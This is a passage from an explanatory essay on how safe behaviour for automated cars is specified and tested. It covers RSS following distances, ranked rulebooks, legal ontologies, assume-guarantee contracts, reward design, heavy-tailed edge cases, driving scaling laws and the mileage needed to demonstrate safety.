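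Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during that time. The front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car at 4. If the rear car accelerates until it responds, it covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second, then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

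The proof that this is enough works by induction. Two cars must come closer than the minimum distance before they can collide. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car starts its response, and the formula is designed so that this response stops it in time. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the model for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on in one lane.

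The proof holds only if the numbers it assumes are correct. If the rear car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared on a slippery road, its braking distance doubles and the minimum gap rises to about 101 metres. Software that wrongly assumed 4 would meet the proof's requirements by keeping a 43-metre gap, but in the worst case the car would hit the stopped car ahead at about 55 km/h.

The 101 metres also depend on the front car still braking at 8, perhaps because it has better tyres or a drier patch of road. If the whole road is slippery and neither car can brake harder than 2, the formula gives only about 26 metres, less than on a dry road. So detecting a slippery road isn't enough to set the right distance. The distance also depends on how much harder the car ahead can brake, which, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge, the car behind cannot determine exactly.

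If a cautious designer assumes that the front car might stop instantly, the last term drops out and the gap at 72 km/h becomes 68 metres. In busy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into that gap, and the car would keep dropping back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, because these define what drivers may assume about one another. The engineering standard IEEE 2846-2022 has since listed a minimum set of assumptions to consider in such models, but according to Salem and colleagues it leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers.

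RSS can also put a number on "clear" in the solid-line case. For two vehicles approaching each other in one lane, the safe distance is long enough for both to respond and stop. The model assumes the one on the wrong side will brake harder. If both are doing 10 metres per second, the car passing the van can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the oncoming car at 3, and the other values stay the same, the safe distance is about 49 metres. Somebody has to choose the response time, though, and a value of 1.5 seconds, which may suit a human driver better, doubles the distance to about 98 metres.

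Sogokon and colleagues report another criticism, that RSS aims to keep the automated car from causing an accident when it should aim to avoid accidents altogether. The rule about avoiding an accident where possible partly addresses this. But when every option ends in a collision, the option that leaves the car least to blame is not always the one that does the least harm, as an experiment with another method showed.

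### Ranking the rules

RSS covers a small part of driving, mostly who must keep away from whom. Rulebooks, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy, cover more (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores a possible course of events. A score of zero means that the car fully obeys the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation.

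The scores matter because a car sometimes has to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. A rule setting a speed limit of 45 km/h could score the time spent above the limit, so that a car that had to exceed it for a moment would keep its score low by slowing down again. If the rule instead scored 0 below the limit and 1 above it, slowing down again would make no difference to the score. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still brakes as hard as it can.

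The designers then rank the rules by importance. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If "avoid collisions" ranks above "stay on your side of the double line", the car crosses the line when it can't stop for an obstacle and the other lane is empty.

The ranking for a stationary vehicle in the lane is less obvious. Censi and colleagues compare four paths:

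| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the lane boundary? | Too close to the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind it | yes | no | yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | no | no | yes |
| c: move out a little | no | yes | no |
| d: move out further | no | yes | no |

Everyone can agree that getting past matters most here and that shorter paths are better, all else being equal. That eliminates path a and puts c ahead of d, but it doesn't settle whether b or c is better. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the car should stay in its lane and squeeze past. If clearance ranks higher, it should move out of the lane to leave more room. When Censi and colleagues ran both rankings in their planning software, it produced the corresponding path each time.

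A rulebook may leave such a pair unranked and let the manufacturer choose, which reflects what the public has and hasn't decided. A complete ranking can produce bad trade-offs, because even a tiny improvement on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one, however large. If clearance ranks above staying within the line, a car that is short of the required clearance would drive further over the line to gain one more centimetre. Designers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and adding their scores, but they then need to decide how many centimetres of clearance should count as much as one metre over the line.

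The experiment about blame used the planner of an adapted Renault Zoe. The researchers simulated the sudden appearance of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the software swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed than if it had swerved. Censi and colleagues write that this kind of ranking fully captures the idea behind RSS.

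They use such cases to argue that a car must settle trolley-type dilemmas, in which every option hurts someone, in a split second. But Burton and colleagues think the trolley problem misleads designers, who should have the car drive cautiously enough to avoid such situations and, where that fails, reduce the energy of the impact. The experiment partly supports them, since its dilemma arose only when two vehicles appeared out of nowhere. Still, any complete ranking implies an answer to the dilemma, whether or not its designers thought about it, so they may as well check what the answer is.

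In 2019, nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules within a limited domain. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. That number is manageable, but it includes only known rules, and the software doesn't detect when a rule is missing. Without the rule about farm animals, for example, it would give a path that sends a herd of cows through a fence the same score as one that doesn't.

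Salem and colleagues also note that the right ranking may vary with the situation, so someone has to specify which ranking applies when. Later researchers proposed rulebooks that adapt to the situation, but these need their own assumptions about what kind of situation the car is in.

### A pedestrian beside the crossing

To make such assumptions visible, Salem and colleagues use an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and their relations that a program can reason with. Engineers and lawyers first write down what the law requires in a scenario and what they must assume to apply it. They then turn this into facts and rules, from which a program called a reasoner derives the manoeuvre the car should perform.

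Their example is a marked pedestrian crossing in Germany. A driver must let people cross if they foreseeably intend to use it. A car can't observe an intention directly, so the researchers assumed that a person near the crossing intends to cross. In simplified form, their rules were:

1. If the lines on the road and the blue sign are present and the car is near them, there is a valid crossing.
2. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
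3. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car must stop.

The researchers divided the road around the car into twelve zones and placed the signs and the pedestrian in them. In the first scenario, the pedestrian stood right beside the crossing, and the reasoner correctly derived that the car should stop.

In the second scenario, the researchers moved the pedestrian slightly, to the pavement between the car and the crossing. This put the pedestrian in a different zone, so the reasoner no longer concluded that anyone was near the crossing. It therefore did not infer that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the car was to keep its lane and speed. Because the pedestrian stepped into the road, the car would have hit them.

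The written legal analysis had treated both pedestrians as near the crossing, but the meaning of "near" changed when the researchers turned the analysis into zones. The step meant to make the specification precise therefore introduced the semantic gap. The reasoner could not detect the gap because the rules did not contradict one another, so a person had to notice the error in the result.

The researchers repaired the rules by removing the condition about the pedestrian's exact position, and found support for this in German court decisions. But with this change, the car stops for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people waiting for a friend. To fix that, the researchers would need to add something like the pedestrian's posture and decide which postures show an intention to cross.

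The researchers modelled only two scenarios, by hand, so their demonstration doesn't show how often such gaps occur in real specifications or whether the method would work for thousands of scenarios. It does show that a small change can be enough to lead to such a gap. The team could also find the faulty step quickly because they had written down the assumption about position.

### Contracts and failed assumptions

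All these methods rely on assumptions about the world, which engineers can write into an assume-guarantee contract of the form "if A holds, the system ensures G". Sogokon and colleagues cite Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, who argue that specifying an automated vehicle's behaviour requires stating assumptions about its environment in such a contract. In a contract for safe following distance, A is that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared and doesn't reverse, the road allows the rear car to brake at 4, and the rear car responds within half a second. G is that the rear car doesn't hit the front car.

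Contracts let engineers divide up the work. The brake supplier guarantees a deceleration of at least 4 m/s² on a road with a certain grip, and the planning team can assume that figure without studying the brakes. If another team's or supplier's guarantee, or a fact about the road, supports every assumption, the guarantee for the whole car follows.

But in logic, a statement of the form "if A, then G" is true whenever A is false. So if a car's contract assumes there is no ice on the road, the car can slide on ice into the one ahead and still have kept its contract.

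Engineers can prepare for such failures by having the car check its assumptions as it drives and switch to a weaker contract when one fails. Suppose the car notices wheel slip and lowers its own expected braking from 4 to 2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it would need the gap of 101 metres, but if the traffic slows to about 12 metres per second (43 km/h), the old gap of 43 metres is enough again. If neither the longer gap nor the lower speed is possible, the car could fall back on a weaker guarantee, such as Fraichard's, that it will be at rest if a collision happens.

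This works only for assumptions that the car can check in time. It may detect poor grip by braking lightly, but it can measure how hard the car ahead can brake only when that car brakes. A monitor also checks only the assumptions that someone wrote down. If nobody thought to include the assumption that the truck ahead keeps its load on board, nothing in the car reacts when that assumption fails, at least until something lands on the road.

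### Specifying by example and by reward

If engineers train the software on examples of good driving, they no longer have to write the specification, but they do have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect. Their example is a network that gives an 83 per cent probability that a pedestrian is in part of a video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26 per cent for a person and 67 per cent for a road sign.

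Demonstrations also leave a lot undetermined. Suppose a thousand recordings show drivers crossing a solid line to pass a stopped van, and in all of them the van has its hazard lights on and the oncoming lane is empty. The software could learn to cross when the lane is empty, when the hazard lights are on, or only when both are true. All three rules fit the recordings and differ only in cases the recordings lack, such as a van with its hazard lights on and a car coming the other way. More data would rule out some interpretations, but rare cases will appear in few recordings. This ambiguity can also slow learning. Demonstrations also include people's bad habits, such as speeding, and software that copies them faithfully will repeat those habits.

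Engineers can try to infer the goal behind the driving instead of copying the movements. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function, a scoring rule under which the observed driving is the best choice. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions always fit. A function that gives zero for everything, for example, makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any recording. Engineers therefore have to add their own preferences about which explanation is most plausible, and these preferences too are part of the specification.

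Censi and colleagues suggest a more limited role for learning. Their rulebooks can use local driving data to set a value such as the preferred clearance, while hand-written safety rules stay at the top of the ranking. Learning then adapts the car to local habits, but it can't outweigh the safety rules or make up for a missing one.

If engineers write the reward themselves, small choices can have absurd consequences. Suppose the car gets 1 point for every metre it travels and loses 1,000 points for a crash, which also ends the trip. A completed trip of 10 kilometres earns 10,000 points, so even if the car crashed at the very start of nine trips out of ten, it would average 100 points per trip, compared with zero for staying parked. For driving and staying parked to score the same at one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about a billion points. The original reward still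 favours fewer crashes when nothing else changes, but a car trained on it will accept a high risk of crashing to travel a little further.

W. Bradley Knox and colleagues used this kind of calculation in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They collected reward functions from published research on reinforcement learning for driving, in which software learns by trial and error to get a high score, and developed eight simple checks for them. One check is whether a successful trip scores higher than standing still, and standing still higher than a crash. Another is how likely a crash would have to be before staying put scored better than driving. Simple arithmetic was enough to find flaws in nearly all the functions they could check, even though specialists had written them. The functions came from research papers, mostly about simulated cars, so the finding does not show that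 commercial fleets use equally bad rewards.

Raising the crash penalty causes other problems. A program that crashes constantly early in training may learn never to move. And no crash penalty settles when the car should cross a solid line. If crossing the line loses 50 points and each second of delay loses 1, the program scores best by crossing whenever it expects to wait longer than 50 seconds. That may be sensible behind a broken-down van, but it is reckless beside a queue at a railway crossing. A designer who adds an exception for railway crossings is writing a list of rules again.

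### A general standard and a safety case

Regulators face the same problem, and several have not written a complete list of rules. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. These must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to travel legally, but defines this as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A car that crosses a solid line to get round a fallen tree would not necessarily fail this test.

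The United Nations rules on vehicles, which many countries apply, use a similar standard. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads and refers to a competent and careful human driver. Its guidance defines this driver numerically for certain situations, such as another car cutting in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. In January 2026, a working party approved a draft of a wider UN regulation on automated driving systems for a vote that June. The draft relies heavily on manufacturers' own safety management, a safety case and the monitoring of cars in service, alongside tests.

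Critics can fairly object that such standards are vague. Careful drivers disagree about when to pass a stopped van, so a manufacturer can't be certain beforehand that its car complies, and after a crash a court may judge the choice in hindsight. It is also unclear whether the standard applies to overall safety or to each decision. A fleet could meet the overall standard by having fewer crashes in a year than careful and competent humans, yet still drive into a flooded road where any such human would have stopped.

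A vague standard does at least apply to cases nobody listed. It covered washed-out roads and runaway sofas before anyone thought of them, whereas a list of rules covers them only once someone adds them. Hart made the same point about human conduct. Where cases vary too much for lawmakers to sort in advance, the law uses a standard such as due care, leaves people to judge what it requires, and lets courts correct them afterwards. Driving tests work similarly. Sogokon and colleagues note that the examiner applies their own interpretation of the Highway Code and watches for violations.

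This reply is convincing about judging a car, but much less so about building one. A court can decide next year whether the car was right to cross the line, while the software has to choose within seconds and needs something more definite than "be careful". An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because people who handle ordinary traffic sensibly tend to be sensible in unfamiliar situations too, but nobody can assume that of software. So a general standard gives people a way to criticise the formulas, rankings and rewards when they produce a bad result, but it doesn't replace them.

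A safety case is meant to connect the two. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The manufacturer might claim that its car will not run into vehicles ahead, argue that it always keeps the RSS distance, and support this with brake tests and driving records. A regulator can then concentrate on the weakest step without having listed every situation. Burton and colleagues write that a safety case should justify both the system's safety in all conditions that meet the case's assumptions and the risk that remains. In 2019, they found no consensus on how to build a convincing safety case for highly automated driving.

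A long document can also hide how little anyone understands. *Understanding* (2026) warns that safety cases may lose touch with the understanding people need to decide whether to deploy a system. It points to the loss of experienced staff, reliance on outside suppliers, and people's habit of believing they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. A regulator can test a manufacturer's understanding with specific questions. On following distance, for example, it could ask how often the cars ahead brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, which the manufacturer can answer only with measurements from the road.

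## How rare situations add up

Engineers can use a fleet's road data to learn about common events within weeks, such as how hard cars usually brake in traffic, but they learn very little about an event that happens once in a hundred million miles. If there are enough kinds of such events, a car will keep encountering them, even though each kind is rare.

### Edge cases, corner cases and novel situations

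An edge case is a rare situation in which some condition is unusual or extreme, such as a flooded road or a sofa on a freeway. In a corner case, every condition is ordinary but the combination is unusual. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives an example of a corner case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Any decent set of training data will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

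A situation is novel if the car's makers didn't prepare for it, however rare or common it is. The San Antonio flood was an edge case but not a novel situation, because Waymo's software already had a response to floods. Everyday sights can also be novel. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

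Engineers use "edge case" and "corner case" inconsistently. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road, and reserves "corner case" for a combination of several extreme values. So when a company blames an incident on an edge case, the label gives little indication of how soon it will happen again.

Rare combinations of ordinary conditions are frequent when counted together. If 100 conditions, such as low sun or a child on a scooter, each occur on one trip in a hundred, independently of the others, then any particular three occur together on only one trip in a million. But there are 161,700 possible sets of three, and about one trip in 13 includes at least one of them. Most of these combinations need no special response from the car, but some do.

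### Heavy tails

A distribution is loosely called heavy-tailed if its rare cases together make up too large a share to ignore. (Strictly, the probability of extreme values must fall more slowly than any exponential curve.) If all kinds of situation are ranked from most common to rarest, and each is half as common as the one before it, the distribution is not heavy-tailed. The first ten kinds make up 99.9 per cent of everything that happens, so engineers who have dealt with those ten have almost finished.

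Suppose the second kind of event is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on down to the 100,000th. This pattern is named after the linguist George Zipf, who found it in word counts. The first ten kinds then make up only 24 per cent of events. The 99,000 kinds after the first 1,000 together make up 38 per cent, although even the most common of these accounts for fewer than one event in 12,000.

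Rare events can also matter because they are severe. Koopman compares severe crashes to the jackpot in the American lottery Powerball, which each ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning. A jackpot of 292 million dollars adds about a dollar to the average value of a ticket. But if someone estimated that value from a million past tickets, there would be a 99.7 per cent chance that none of them had won the jackpot, and the estimate would then leave out that dollar.

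### Two worlds with the same failure rate

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used two invented cases to show how a heavy tail affects testing. Both have the same rate of surprises, meaning situations that the car handles unsafely because nobody prepared it for them. With all his distances divided by 100, they look like this:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
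| Each kind occurs once per | million miles | billion miles |
| Surprises before testing | one per 10,000 miles | one per 10,000 miles |
| Kinds met in 10 million test miles | almost certainly all | about 1,000 |
| Surprises left after fixing those | almost certainly none | one per 10,100 miles |

In World A, each kind of surprise turns up about ten times during the test, so the engineers have plenty of chances to find and fix it. In World B, the fleet also meets about 1,000 surprises and the engineers fix them all, but 99 per cent of the kinds never appear. After 10 million miles, the car meets surprises only 1 per cent less often. To halve the rate, the fleet would have to drive about 690 million miles.

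Real roads probably mix the two worlds. If half of the surprises are the kind found in World A and half the kind found in World B, the rate of surprises falls from one per 10,000 miles to about one per 20,000 over the first 10 million miles. The next 10 million miles lower it by only about 1 per cent, though the developers may well expect them to halve it again. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them.

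The example assumes that each repair covers only one kind of surprise. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that rare problems differ in kind, so patching one won't fix the others and the failure rate will never get close to zero. This is too pessimistic for hazards that a car can handle with the same general response, such as sofas and wardrobes. If every repair in World B covered a family of 100 related kinds, there would be only 1,000 families, and 10 million miles would remove about 63 per cent of the surprises instead of 1 per cent.

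Repairs can also fail, or introduce new faults. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted driving behavior harder to correct, but calls this speculation. He thinks the aim has always been to catch enough edge cases that people can accept the remaining risk, rather than all of them. He expects reaching that point to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all.

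### Estimating how much is still unseen

Developers don't know which world they are in, but how soon they see a repeat is a clue. In World A, the fleet will more likely than not have met the same kind of surprise twice by its thirteenth surprise, after about 130,000 miles. In World B, a repeat becomes that likely only after about 370 surprises, or 3.7 million miles.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to turn such repeats into a number during their wartime code-breaking, and Good published it in 1953. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly

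(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of events seen).

If a fleet has logged 200 surprises, and 60 kinds of surprise appear exactly once, the chance that the next surprise is a new kind is about 60/200, or 30 per cent. In World B, the test yields about 1,000 surprises and about 990 kinds that appear once, so the estimate is 99 per cent, which is correct. In World A, the same number of surprises falls into 100 kinds, and very probably none of them appears only once, so the estimate is zero. The calculation can be done without knowing how many kinds exist.

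The engineers have to keep counting each kind of situation even after the car can handle it. If they stop, every kind in the log will have appeared only once, and the estimate will be 100 per cent in both worlds.

The estimate also assumes that events arrive independently and that their mix stays the same, which is doubtful on real roads. Koopman notes that a power cut can cause many robotaxis to meet edge cases at the same time. Hundreds of entries for dark traffic lights would then make the log look far more complete than it is. The mix also changes when the cars start driving in a new city or go through their first winter.

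The estimated chance of meeting something new also depends on how finely the engineers sort events. A second flood is a repeat if they count all floods as one kind, but it is probably new if they distinguish floods by depth, lighting and type of road. A 1 per cent chance of something new may be reassuring if most of the new things are strange-looking bins, but not if most are washed-out bridges.

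### Why rare kinds are harder to learn

In Koopman's example, a kind of surprise counts as fixed once the fleet has met it, but a learned component may need many instances of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that the amount of data needed rises much faster than rarity does. Both work at Mobileye and helped write the RSS model.

They blame a combination of two properties of driving data. Most driving is routine, and many situations allow several correct actions, but a recording shows only the one the driver chose. To work out the effect, they construct an artificial learning problem. Nine in ten examples belong to a common type with two equally correct answers, and a coin toss decides which one the network is given. The rest belong to many rare types, each with a single correct answer that the network cannot infer from the other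 types. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which means it processes one example at a time and adjusts its numbers slightly to bring its output closer to the given answer.

Take a rare kind that makes up a share *p* of the examples. To learn it, the network has to shift its numbers in one particular direction. Among *T* examples, the kind appears about *pT* times and always pushes the same way, so

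signal ≈ pT.

The common examples push too, but at random, because their answers are coin tosses. These pushes mostly cancel out, though not completely. Someone who takes 100 steps, each forwards or backwards on a coin toss, typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, and after *T* steps the distance is about √T. Only a small part of each push lies along the direction that matters for the rare kind. If each example consists of *d* numbers, that part is about 1/√d of the whole, so

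noise ≈ √(T/d).

The network can reliably learn the rare kind only if the signal is at least about as large as the noise. Setting pT ≥ √(T/d) and solving for T gives, up to a constant,

T ≥ 1/(d p²).

With d = 1,000, a kind of situation that makes up a thousandth of the data needs about 1,000 examples in all, so the network may need only one example of it. A kind that is a thousand times rarer, making up a millionth of the data, needs a million times as much data. That is about a billion examples, including about 1,000 of that kind.

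To get from one kind to the whole tail, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a Zipf pattern in which the frequency of kind number *i* is proportional to 1/i^β. The smaller β is, the heavier the tail. If the network has learned every kind down to number *i*, its remaining error ε is the combined share of all the rarer kinds, which is proportional to 1/i^(β−1). The frequency of kind *i* is then proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this in place of *p* gives

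T ≥ 1/(d ε^(2β/(β−1))),

so the error falls no faster than T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). They work out two cases:

| | β = 2 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls as | T^(−0.25) | T^(−0.1) |
| Data needed to halve the error | 16 times as much | 1,024 times as much |
| Data needed to cut it a hundredfold | 10^8 times as much | 10^20 times as much |

The tail alone would cause only part of this. If the network needed only a fixed number of examples of each kind, T would grow as 1/p and both exponents would double. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives this faster rate for a Zipf tail and reports experiments that come close to it. For a tail index of 1.5, it predicts an exponent of 0.333 and measures 0.340. At this rate, a hundredfold cut at β = 1.25 would take 10^10 times the data, and the coin tosses raise that to 10^20 times.

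The algebra is easy to check, but it is hard to know how much applies to real cars. The network has a single hidden layer, and the claim that deeper networks would do even worse is a conjecture. The derivation also covers only plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers often use methods that adapt the size of each adjustment. The answers for the rare kinds are arbitrary, so learning about sofas can never help with wardrobes, which probably makes the problem harder than driving.

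The formula also assumes that examples appear in training as often as they occur naturally. Because T depends on 1/p², engineers who show the network a rare kind of example ten times as often cut the required training a hundredfold, provided they have enough different recordings of it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites work by Sorscher and colleagues, who did better than power-law learning, both in theory and in practice, by selecting their data.

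A heavy tail in the data does not guarantee slow learning. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model of training, that power-law data are neither sufficient nor necessary for a power-law learning curve. If the correct answer hardly depends on the rare features, their rarity does little to slow learning.

Mobileye also sells an alternative to pure end-to-end learning, and the post ends with a link to the company's tool for finding failures. These commercial interests don't affect the derivation, but they are a reason to look closely at the choice of β. The conclusion depends on β, and the post never measures it for driving.

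### The Chinchilla figure

As evidence that such slow learning happens in practice, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla law for language models. According to them, it gives an exponent below 0.1 for the fall in error with more data. The law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

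L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *N* is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and *D* is the amount of training text. The exponent for data is 0.28. An earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) reported about 0.095, and the post may have confused the two.

With an exponent of 0.1, cutting error a hundredfold takes 10^20 times as much data, according to the post's calculation. With an exponent of 0.28, it takes 100^(1/0.28), or about 14 million times as much. That is still dauntingly large, but about seven trillion times smaller.

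A defender of the post could reply that the exponents describe different things. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law to the whole loss, as *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) describes, while the 0.28 applies only to the part that more data can remove. For a very large model, Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 2.34 at 10 billion pieces of text and 1.87 at a trillion. A pure power law through those two points would have an exponent of about 0.05. But on this reading, no amount of data could achieve the hundredfold cut, because the loss cannot fall below 1.69. Much of that minimum comes from sentences having several acceptable continuations, whereas a car that picks one of several safe paths has not made an error.

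Newer work also points to faster rates than the post suggests. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports exponents of around 1/3 for the later part of language-model training. Theories based on the statistics of language predict 0.14 to 0.19, which fits only the early part. The post associates language with β = 2, for which its own formula gives 0.25, much closer to Hoffmann's 0.28 than to 0.1.

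### Measured scaling laws for driving

Measurements on driving models are better evidence than measurements on text models. The largest published study is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues. It uses 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles. The researchers trained 84 models of different sizes, which used five seconds of traffic to predict how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

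As they used more computing power to train larger models on more data, the loss fell approximately as a power law. They found that a hundredfold increase in computing power is best used to make the model about 18 times as large and the dataset about 8 times as large. Because these figures show how to divide computing power between model size and data, rather than how fast errors fall with data alone, they are not directly comparable with 0.1 or 0.28.

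Baniodeh and colleagues also had the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time among other road users, some of whom could react to it. A run failed if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures became less frequent as computing power grew. This is better evidence than the loss, because a model can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly once its own mistakes change the scene. But the failure count combines collisions with runs in which the car was merely too slow, so it does not show how quickly collisions declined.

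Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's summary for the public, says developers can begin to "know with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance. The technical report, however, warns that the tests cover too small a range of computing power to establish a power law for driving performance. It also finds that a power law plus a constant fits all the results better. The constant may be a real floor, or it may come from the limited data and the simplified description of each scene.

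In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues, working with NVIDIA, trained end-to-end models on amounts of data ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes the gains as roughly log-linear, meaning that performance improves by about the same amount each time the data doubles. The first doubling takes 16 more hours of driving, and the last takes 4,096.

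Naumann and colleagues kept the mix of roads, light and weather the same at every dataset size, so they measured the gain from adding more of the same kind of data. A different mix may do better. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random. This supports the remedy that the Mobileye derivation suggests, at least for rare situations that someone has already recorded. Developers may also be able to get more out of each recording. *DriveVLA-W0* reports that training a model to predict how the scene will develop, as well as what the driver did, increases the benefit of additional data.

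All these curves are averages, and routine driving dominates them. In the NVIDIA data, 91.8 per cent of the examples show a car keeping its lane. If one scene in a hundred is rare, a model that fails in 1 per cent of routine scenes and half of rare ones has an overall failure rate of about 1.5 per cent. If more data halves the routine failures but doesn't reduce the rare ones, the overall rate still falls by a third, to about 1 per cent. As further data removes the remaining routine failures, the rate levels off at 0.5 per cent. On a graph, rare scenes that the model never learns to handle would look just like the constant in Waymo's results, although Baniodeh and colleagues suspect other causes.

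Separate curves for rare situations would help tell these explanations apart. Naumann and colleagues plot lane keeping, lane changes and turns separately, but drivers do all of these every day. A curve for flooded roads or police traffic breaks would need many recorded examples of each, with more than a handful in the test set.

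## How rare situations are tested

Developers can test how a car handles rare situations by driving it until it has met enough of them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far developers would have to drive. The distances help explain why so much testing takes place in simulation.

### Road miles

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars kill no more often than this, and that nobody dies during the test. If the chance of a death is F in each mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, or very nearly e^(−nF). For 95 per cent confidence, n has to be so large that cars with a death rate of F would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting that far without a death:

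e^(−nF) = 0.05

n = −ln 0.05 / F = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Even cars safer than human drivers would often fail this test. Cars with half the human death rate would have a 22 per cent chance of covering the distance without a death, and cars with a tenth of it would have a 74 per cent chance. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, a developer needs more than 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same comparison takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

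On a mailing list about system safety in December 2025, Koopman called the RAND report dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that he saw nothing dated about the questions or the calculations, and that aerospace researchers had reached similar conclusions almost 25 years before the report. The arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown, and Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by 2026. Many of those miles were ordinary taxi service, so evidence that might have justified releasing the cars came only after their release.

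The formula also assumes that F is the same in every mile, but a software update, a new city or the first winter can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 150 million miles without a death, gets new software and drives another 125 million without one. A strict assessor would count only the last 125 million miles, which support a claim that the death rate is at most 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Counting all 275 million would be too generous, because the update may have introduced a fault.

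Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a position between these two. In their example, a car drives in one city with the same software, first in winter and then in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. The method considers all the prior beliefs that fit statements like this one, and takes the lowest confidence that any of them would give. On that basis, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. This is a favourable case, since summer is easier than winter and the software is unchanged. The researchers leave software updates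 to future work.

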